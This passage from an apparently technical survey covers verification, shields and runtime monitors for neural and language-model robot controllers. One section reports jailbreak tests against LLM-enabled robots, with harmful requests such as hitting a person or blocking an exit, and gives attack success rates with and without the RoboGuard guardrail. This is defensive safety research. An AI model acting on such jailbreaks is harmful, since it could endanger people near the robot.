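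A language model can also write a small network that then runs without it, which makes the queries fast again. In Gross's *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), two much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote every weight of networks with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On three tasks, all 18 networks reached the best possible probability, including 0.822 for crossing the icy grid. The largest model checked had 16,496 states.

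### Memory, camera images and retraining

Five robots on the earlier 100-cell map have 10 billion joint positions. If a policy keeps each robot on its own loop of 20 cells, they can reach only 3.2 million of these positions. At the bridge study's speed of about 545 states per second, COOL-MC would need 1.6 hours for the resulting chain. At one state per second, a language model would need 37 days.

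Adding memory to the policy can undo this gain, because COOL-MC requires the action to depend only on the current state, so anything the policy stores has to become part of that state. A crossing policy that uses the last five combinations of cell and h could have up to 6⁵ = 7,776 histories instead of six combinations. A recurrent network stores a list of real numbers that changes at every step and may never repeat exactly, so the exploration might never finish.

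Camera images cause a different problem, because one state of the model corresponds to many images with different lighting, clothing and backgrounds. Measuring the detector's error rate and including it in the model is usually better than rendering one image per state, since the result would then cover only those images. Suppose the detector misses a person in the crossing 1% of the time, independently at each step, and never reports one who isn't there. The waiting robot then enters an occupied crossing about once in 400 crossings. If glare lasting several seconds causes the misses, they are not independent and the model has to include the glare.

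Retraining a network can change its action in any state, so an earlier verification result no longer applies. In one run where a language model wrote the network, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. The first network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of states with an optimal action from 38% to 98%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0 because a few actions on the taxi's route were wrong. After the model checker reported the failure, one more edit restored the probability to 1. When a check takes a minute, an engineer can repeat it after every training run.

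### Enclosing every run of a neural controller

The usual approach for continuous motion is reachability analysis. A program starts with a set of states, such as every position within 10 centimetres of the dock, and computes a set that contains every output the network could give for them. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the robot could pass through before the network's next decision. The program repeats these steps from the resulting set. If no enclosure touches an unsafe region, no run from the starting set reaches one within the time covered. Because the enclosures include the motion between decisions, this also rules out the robot crossing an obstacle during that time.

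The enclosures are larger than the true sets, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose a robot's position x is between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −x, and the next position is x + 0.5u. The true range halves at every step. A program that records only that u is between −1 and 1, and not that it depends on x, computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. Good tools therefore track how the network's output depends on its input.

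Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition in which four such tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, worked on 12 benchmarks. The organizers ran them all on the same hardware, and Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four repeatable. CORA's results show what is possible:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA's result |
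|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | 2 s | Violated |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Proved in 5 s |
| Unicycle-type car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Cart on a spring, three controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 for two of them | 5 or 20 s | All proved in 2 to 9 s |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s and 2 s |
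| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | not stated | 10 s | Proved in 227 s for a smaller starting set |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | not stated | 0.4 or 1 s | One violated, one undecided |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, eight cases | 3, plus the last advice | nine networks of 5 × 20 | 10 steps | Three proved, five violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 1 s | Proved in 4 s |

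The violations CORA reports are real for the model. When a simulation breaks the requirement, CORA also encloses that run to make sure that rounding did not cause the violation.

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor requirement but not the four-variable docking one. Docking starts from a square 36 metres wide and lasts 40 seconds, and its enclosure kept growing even though the simulations looked stable. For the cart with a pole, CORA succeeded only after each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

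The training method can make the proof much easier. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the requirement for that network about 180 times faster than for the other.

The tools do not all check the same system. In the benchmarks, the controller updates its command at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as updating continuously. An engineer whose controller runs ten times per second should check whether this difference matters.

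### From a few seconds to an endless patrol

These results cover only a limited time, so they cannot show on their own whether a policy satisfies GF a, which requires visiting a infinitely often. A run may visit a in that time and never return, or miss it and then visit it infinitely often later.

A result over a bounded time can prove GF a ∧ GF b if the robot always returns to the set of states it started in. Suppose the tool shows that from every state in a set S, the robot visits a and then b, and is back in S after exactly 60 seconds. The same result then applies to every following 60 seconds, so the robot visits both a and b infinitely often. This requires that the network and the equations don't change over time, and that the states in S include the controller's memory. The proof would still fail if a person could block the crossing indefinitely, so the engineer would need to assume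 a limit on how long people stay.

Another way to prove an endless requirement is to find a certificate, a function whose value shows that the robot keeps making progress. Manganaris and colleagues mention Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics as certificates that software can learn for neural controllers. For an LTL formula with a deterministic Büchi automaton, the certificate V takes the robot's state and the automaton's state as input. V is never negative, and every step that does not reach an accepting automaton state lowers it by at least a fixed amount ε. If V never exceeds M, the robot takes at most M/ε steps between visits to accepting states.

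For the robot in the 10-metre corridor, a simple certificate is its distance from the region it must visit next. This distance is at most 8 metres and falls by at least 0.8 metres with each move, so the robot reaches the region within 10 moves. This proves that the robot carries out the patrol, and the proof needs no grid. VeriLHyS's descent functions work similarly.

When nobody can write such a function V by hand, a neural network can represent it. Training reduces V's violations at sampled states, and a verifier then searches the whole state space for a state where V does not decrease. Any state it finds is added to the training data. Poor training can delay the proof but cannot make it false, because the proof depends only on the verifier. If the motion is random, V has to decrease on average instead of at every step, and the conclusion holds with probability 1.

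The verifier has to analyze the policy network, the dynamics and the certificate network together. If it checks small cells one by one, the number of checks multiplies with each added variable, as in a grid abstraction. For this reason, published examples for general LTL or omega-regular properties of continuous systems have tended to have only a few variables. Failure to find a certificate does not prove that the policy violates the property, because a larger network or longer training might have produced one.

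### How many test runs are enough

Statistical checking only requires running the policy, so it also works for policies that have memory, take camera images as input or have billions of parameters. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when n is about 3/p. So if n runs produce no failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

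| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

A hundred computers could finish the runs in the last row in three weeks, but doing that many on real robots would be impractical. The target is reasonable, because a fleet that makes 10,000 crossings a day with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail about once every 100 days. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineer would need about 4.7 million runs to show the same rate.

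The property must be one that can be decided from a finite run, such as an LTLf formula or "reach b within two minutes". The runs must also be collected under the conditions the robot will meet, as slip-rate measurements must be.

Retraining can also make the calculation misleading. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, tests each with n runs and deploys one that had no failures. If every policy has a failure rate of 3/n, each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should test the chosen policy with new runs.

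### Combining tests with proofs

An engineer can reduce the number of runs by proving part of the requirement. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for systems with learned components, such as cameras that use neural networks. It divides a system into parts and gives each part a contract, which is a guarantee of how the part will behave if certain assumptions hold. The contracts use an extension of LTLf that can compare numbers. The evidence for a contract may be a set of simulations, a proof that the proof checker Lean verifies, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

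The tool combines the evidence for different contracts by adding their maximum failure probabilities and multiplying their confidence levels. For example, if one contract holds with probability at least 0.99 and another with probability at least 0.98, both hold with probability at least 0.97. Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the tests were independent.

The first case study is an automatic brake that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's specification applies if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's applies in clear air. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reading is. A proof therefore covers the 35% of situations in which both specifications apply, and the simulations can concentrate on the rest. The second case study is a drone flying along a wall in wind,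 where proofs and assumptions cover 53% of situations.

| After eight hours of simulation | Testing the whole system | With proofs and assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake keeps its distance, probability at least | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone keeps clear of the wall and floor and makes progress, probability at least | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the upper bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about as expected from skipping 53% of the simulations. With the same saving, verifying a failure rate of one in a million would still take about 1.4 million simulations. To verify rates that low, the proofs would have to cover nearly every situation.

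The task in both studies is also easier than in a real system, because Vin and colleagues modelled the sensors by adding errors to the true distances and positions. Neither study ran a neural network on camera images. The results depend on the manufacturers' specifications being correct, and nobody has yet shown how well the results transfer from the simulator to a real vehicle.

Dividing a system into parts helps most when the system changes often. After retraining the camera's network, the team has to repeat only the tests that involve the camera, and the proofs about the brake controller remain valid. Writing the proofs has also become easier. The Lean proofs for the brake took significant time to write by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checks both in the same way.

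| Method | Model required | Properties | Largest case above | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced Markov chain | Finite MDP with known probabilities | PCTL in published studies; LTL possible through Storm | 27,856 states; 691 with a language model choosing actions | Too many reachable states, slow queries, or a policy with memory |
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and the network's weights | Safety and reaching a target within a time limit | 12 variables, 3 × 64 neurons, 5 s | The enclosure grows until it touches an unsafe region |
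| Neural certificate | Equations for one step, the network's weights and an automaton | LTL, including endless recurrence | A few variables | Training finds no certificate, or the verifier runs out of time |
| Statistical testing | Simulator or real robot | Anything a finite run can decide | Failure rate of at most 0.19%, with proofs covering 53% of situations | Rare failures need too many runs, or the test conditions are unrealistic |

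## Shields and monitors for a running agent

If a policy is too complex to verify before it runs, a shield can still protect the robot by blocking or replacing any action that could lead to a violation of the specification. The shield is a small component between the policy and the actuators. A monitor only checks the run against the specification and reports the result.

*Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced shields and tested them on hardware designs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

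### Building a shield for the crossing

Suppose the robot's moves never fail and it sees h, whether a person is in the crossing, before each move. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues then takes five steps:

1. Take the safety part of the requirement, G(h → ¬c), and leave out GF a and GF b.
2. Translate it into an automaton that recognizes bad prefixes. This one has two states, "fine" and "violated", and a step with both h and c leads to "violated" for good.
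3. Combine the automaton with an abstraction of the surroundings. Here the abstraction contains the corridor's movement rules and lets people come and go at any step. The result is a game with four states: the robot in a, c or b with no violation so far, and one state for all violated runs.
4. Compute the winning region. Start with every state except "violated", and remove any state in which some value of h leaves the robot without a move that stays in the region. Repeat until nothing changes. In this game nothing is removed, because the robot can always stay in a or b and can always leave c.
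5. For each state and value of h, keep every move that stays in the winning region.

| Robot's cell | Allowed if h is false | Allowed if h is true |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, c | a |
| c | a, c, b | a, b |
| b | b, c | b |

A synthesized controller needs only one winning move in each situation, but the shield allows all of them and lets the agent choose. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a later violation would be possible whatever the agent did next.

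In the crossing, the shield only needs to look one step ahead. It must look further ahead in Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, where the level must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening it above 93 litres, several seconds before the tank could overflow. The game for this example has 602 states.

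### Why the robot may never reach b

This shield blocks only moves that could complete a bad prefix. GF *b* has no bad prefixes, so the shield never intervenes, even if the agent stays in *a* forever.

A deadline turns the visit into a safety requirement. Suppose the robot must reach b within 20 steps and nobody stays in the crossing for more than three steps in a row. From a, the robot may need five steps: three to wait, one to enter c and one to reach b. The new shield lets the agent wait for up to 15 steps, then makes it enter at the first free step. This works only if people keep to the three-step limit.

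### Offering safe actions or correcting chosen ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can restrict its choices to a list, whereas post-shields work with any algorithm and even with a fixed policy. However, a post-shield's choice of replacement action can affect the robot's progress. If a person arrives while the robot is in c and the agent chooses to stay, both a and b are safe replacements. A post-shield that always picks a would send a robot bound for b back to where it started. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

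The engineer also has to decide what reward the agent gets during training when the shield replaces its action. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid unsafe actions but does not guarantee that it will. If the agent instead gets the reward earned by the replacement, it may never learn to avoid the unsafe action. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

### Absolute and probabilistic shields

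The shield above allows no risk. If the wheels can slip, the opponent in the game also controls the slips, so c is no longer in the winning region and the shield never lets the robot leave a.

A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small enough risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. With the earlier figures, a 0.1 chance of slipping and a 0.2 chance of a person at each step, the risks are:

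| Situation | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| In a or b, crossing free | Enter c | 0.020 |
| In a or b, crossing occupied | Enter c | 0.9 |
| In c, crossing free | Leave | 0.002 |
| In c, crossing free | Stay | 0.022 |
| In c, crossing occupied | Leave | 0.1 |
| In c, crossing occupied | Stay | 1 |

A threshold of 0.05 lets the robot cross when the crossing is free, while a threshold of 0.01 stops it from crossing at all. If a person arrives while the robot is in c, no action meets either threshold, so the shield chooses the least risky action, which is to leave.

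The threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. An agent could enter c and stay there, at a permitted risk of 0.022 per action, until a person arrived. Leaving would then cause a clash with probability 0.1, twice the threshold. The risk also adds up over repeated crossings.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues solve this problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a violation budget for the whole run. Their shield stores the remaining budget and allows a choice only if the expected budget afterward is no larger than the current one. With a budget of 0.05, the robot could make two crossings. If both went well, the shield would allow a third with a probability of only about one third.

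### Tools, sizes and effects on reward

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) extends the model checker Storm to compute shields for models in the PRISM language. It also offers a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. A relative threshold of 0.95 blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below 95% of the safest action's. It never blocks every action, and in the crossing it allows the same actions as the absolute threshold of 0.05 with its fallback.

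TempestPy, the 2026 Python version, connects to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. These lines compute a shield from the earlier model with slipping wheels:

```
factory = ShieldFactory(
    model="crossing.prism",
    property='Pmin=? [ F "clash" ]',
)
shield = factory.build(ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05))
```

The user also writes a function that converts each observation into values of the model's variables, then wraps the training environment in a pre-shield or post-shield.

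Synthesis was fast in the 2017 experiments, mainly because the abstractions were small. For the car, the shield's input recorded only which walls were less than 60 pixels away.

| Task | Time to build the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | under 1 s | Same optimal policy, found sooner |
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid with bombs | 2 s | Faster learning, no violations |
| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Best path found only with three ranked actions and no penalties |
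| Car driving around a block | 2 s | Faster learning and no crashes; without a shield, still crashing at the end |
| The video game Seaquest | not stated | Same score, no violations |

Pranger and colleagues built shields for a robot that shares a warehouse with other robots, using games with 5,184 to 186,624 states. TempestPy still stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer name as its main limitation.

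In tests on a slippery grid beside lava, an agent with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava. On another grid, where an opponent tried to catch the agent, only the shielded agent learned to reach the goal reliably.

Once computed, a shield for a small model is a table, so choosing a response takes one lookup. Working out the current state from the sensors usually takes longer. For continuous motion, *Uppaal Coshy (2025)* describes a tool that builds shields for systems with random disturbances and stores them compactly as decision trees. As with any grid abstraction, the number of cells in a grid-based shield grows exponentially with the number of variables.

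An engineer normally has to rebuild a shield when the floor plan changes. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) presents UCLearn, a tool that avoids some of this work. For each possible controller output, UCLearn learns a condition on the environment under which that output is safe. The conditions are short formulas in CTL, a branching-time logic without probabilities. In a new environment, UCLearn checks which conditions hold, assembles a controller and verifies it.

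Conditions learned from a single 2-by-2 grid also worked on larger grids with obstacles, where UCLearn was more than ten times faster than ordinary synthesis. The final verification is necessary. In one example, UCLearn learned its conditions from processors that signal when they are busy. The resulting controller failed on processors that signal only once they are overloaded, so UCLearn had to learn new ones.

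### Wrong models, hidden states and other robots

A shield can fail without warning if its abstraction is wrong. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot wins the game as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, and every action counts as safe from then on. If a person stays in the crossing for a fourth step, the shield with the 20-step deadline no longer blocks any action, and the agent may drive in. The engineer should add a rule for this case, such as stopping the robot or switching to the shield without the deadline.

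A less obvious problem is that a shield can miss the required safety level because its probabilities are estimated from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from single estimates with ones built from intervals that contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. With small and moderate samples, the single-estimate shields often missed the required level. The interval shields met it, but they restricted the agent more cautiously, so it earned less reward until more data arrived. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build any shield. Each safety rate comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the interval shields than the experiments.

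*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments (2022)* addresses the case where no model exists, by learning one while the agent trains. The shield may fail to block a danger that the learned model does not yet contain.

Partial observation also weakens a shield. If the camera misses a person, the shield receives the same false value of h as the policy and lets the robot in. A separate sensor for the shield, such as a light barrier at the crossing, would remove this shared fault. If the robot cannot see people at all, an absolute shield must allow only actions that are safe in every state the robot might be in, so it blocks c altogether. In general, such a shield has to track sets of possible states, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets. The 2021 version of TEMPEST requires full observation.

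When several robots share a space, each shield needs an assumption about what the other robots will do. Suppose two robots share the corridor and only one can be in c at a time. If each shield treats the other robot as an opponent, neither robot can ever enter. If each shield assumes that the other robot will keep out, both could enter together. One solution lets the first robot be in c only at even steps and the second only at odd steps. Each shield enforces this rule for its own robot and relies on the other shield to do the same, so it needs to track only its own robot's cell and whether the step is even.

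*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems (2024)* uses separate shields that rely on one another's guarantees. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding (2021)* uses either one shield for all the agents or several that each cover part of the state space. A single shield can coordinate the agents more freely, but it has to cover every combination of their positions.

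### Monitors and three-valued verdicts

A monitor checks the run after each step and gives one of three verdicts. "True" means every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" means none does, and "unknown" means some do and others do not.

One way to build a monitor is to translate both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and delete every state from which no accepting run exists. The monitor then tracks the states each automaton could be in. The verdict is "false" if no states remain in the formula's automaton, and "true" if none remain in the negation's.

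| Formula | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| F b | When the robot reaches b | Never |
| G(h → ¬c) | Never | When h and c hold together |
| ¬b U a | If the robot reaches a first | If it reaches b first |
| GF a | Never | Never |
| G(call → F b) | Never | Never |
| Reach b within 20 steps | When the robot reaches b in time | After 20 steps without b |

No finite run is enough to confirm or refute `G F a` (visit `a` infinitely often), because the robot can always start or stop visiting `a` later. Accordingly, Spot's `ltl2tgba -M -D 'G F a'` produces a one-state monitor that accepts every input.

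A formula is monitorable if every finite run has some continuation that settles the verdict. The full crossing requirement is monitorable because a clash is always possible and would settle the verdict. But this does not ensure that a monitor will detect a failed patrol. If a robot stays parked in region a, the verdict remains "unknown" forever. A useful substitute for the patrol requirement is "visit region a at least once in every 300 steps", which a monitor can refute.

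R2U2 and Copilot both avoid the problem by using bounded or past-time formulas. R2U2 uses a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a time limit, so every verdict arrives eventually. It can run as C code or on a reconfigurable chip, and engineers have used it to distinguish faults in a knee joint of NASA's humanoid Robonaut 2. Copilot, also from NASA, translates monitors written in a Haskell-based language into C code that needs a fixed amount of memory. When a condition is met, the code calls a function that the engineer supplies, for example to stop the motors. A companion tool, Ogma, can turn requirements written in FRET into Copilot monitors and generate the code that connects them to ROS 2.

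A monitor for G(h → ¬c) raises an alarm only after the robot and the person are in the crossing together. Monitoring the shield's abstraction gives an earlier warning. If the shield assumes reliable moves, the monitor can compare each commanded cell with the cell the robot reaches. At the slip rate given earlier, it would detect a slip after ten attempted moves on average, whereas a clash happens about once in 46 crossings.

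### Checking plans from language models

A language model that plans for a robot usually outputs a list of actions, such as "go to the lab, inspect the bench". Software can check the whole list against a temporal-logic rule before the robot moves.

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks a robot's proposed plan in two stages. First, a separate language model receives general rules, such as "do not harm people", and a map of the objects and regions the robot has found. From these it writes LTL formulas about specific actions in that place. It does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it drop a rule. Then the Spot library translates the formulas into an automaton that checks the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, RoboGuard discards it and controls the robot using the safety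 formulas alone.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on 70 harmful requests in three simulated settings, including ones to block an emergency exit or hit a person. Both the planner and the rule writer used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
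| Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak with full access to RoboGuard | not tested | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks. RoboGuard also stopped all 35 jailbreak attempts on a real wheeled robot. By the calculation for test runs, that result rules out only failure rates above about 8%. The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but these were variations on seven behaviours.

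Ravichandran and colleagues report that each check adds one language-model query of about 4,300 tokens, but they don't give the delay in seconds. The query probably accounts for nearly all of the delay, since the automaton takes only one transition per action.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to motion. It learns an STL rule from recordings of acceptable driving or walking-pace navigation. The rule limits quantities such as speed and the distance to people. Before each action, the software checks the planned path against the rule and requests a new plan if the path violates it.

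Nukapotula and colleagues also used the rule as a shield for a driving policy based on a vision-language model. The shield predicts five steps ahead for each possible action and replaces a bad choice with the action that has the highest robustness. Collisions fell from 14 to 4, and the driving score rose slightly, from 63.0 to 65.6. The replacement is only the best action available, so it may still break the rule.

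### Errors in the plan and errors in the rule

*SLoSa (2026)* separates three ways in which a language model's plan can fail. The software first checks whether the robot can carry out each action, then whether the plan is safe, and finally whether it reaches the goal. These checks take the rule and the goal as given, so two further sources of error need tests of their own:

| Error | Example at the crossing | How to find it |
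|---|---|---|
| Impossible action | Go straight from a to b | Check each action's preconditions |
| Unsafe plan | Enter c while a person is there | Check the plan against the rule |
| Goal missed | Stay in a | Check the final state |
| Wrong rule | The translation forbids b instead of c | Review the formula and try it on example traces |
| Wrong map or sensor reading | The map omits the person | Test the perception system |

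RoboGuard's remaining failures came from wrong or missing rules, because its automaton enforces whatever formula it receives. The rule writer sometimes had to recognize, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed its step-by-step reasoning before writing formulas but kept the same plan check, the success rate of attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

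EvoPlan's learned rule for moving among pedestrians also misses some bad behavior. Nukapotula and colleagues tested it by altering good recordings in various ways to make them worse. The rule rejected only 46% of the recordings with the alteration it missed most often. A robot could therefore obey the rule at every step and still behave in ways that the people who made the recordings would have avoided.

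A rule can also require something the robot cannot do. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) translates commands into STL and uses reachability analysis to reject impossible ones before planning starts. In one test, GPT-4o judged an impossible mission feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 could not determine whether it was. The reachability check rejected the mission for all three translations and identified the impossible part.

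This filter checks the parts of a formula separately, so it can miss conflicts between them. For example, a robot can satisfy "be in a at noon" or "be in b at noon", but not both. The filter also cannot detect when a feasible formula means something different from the command.
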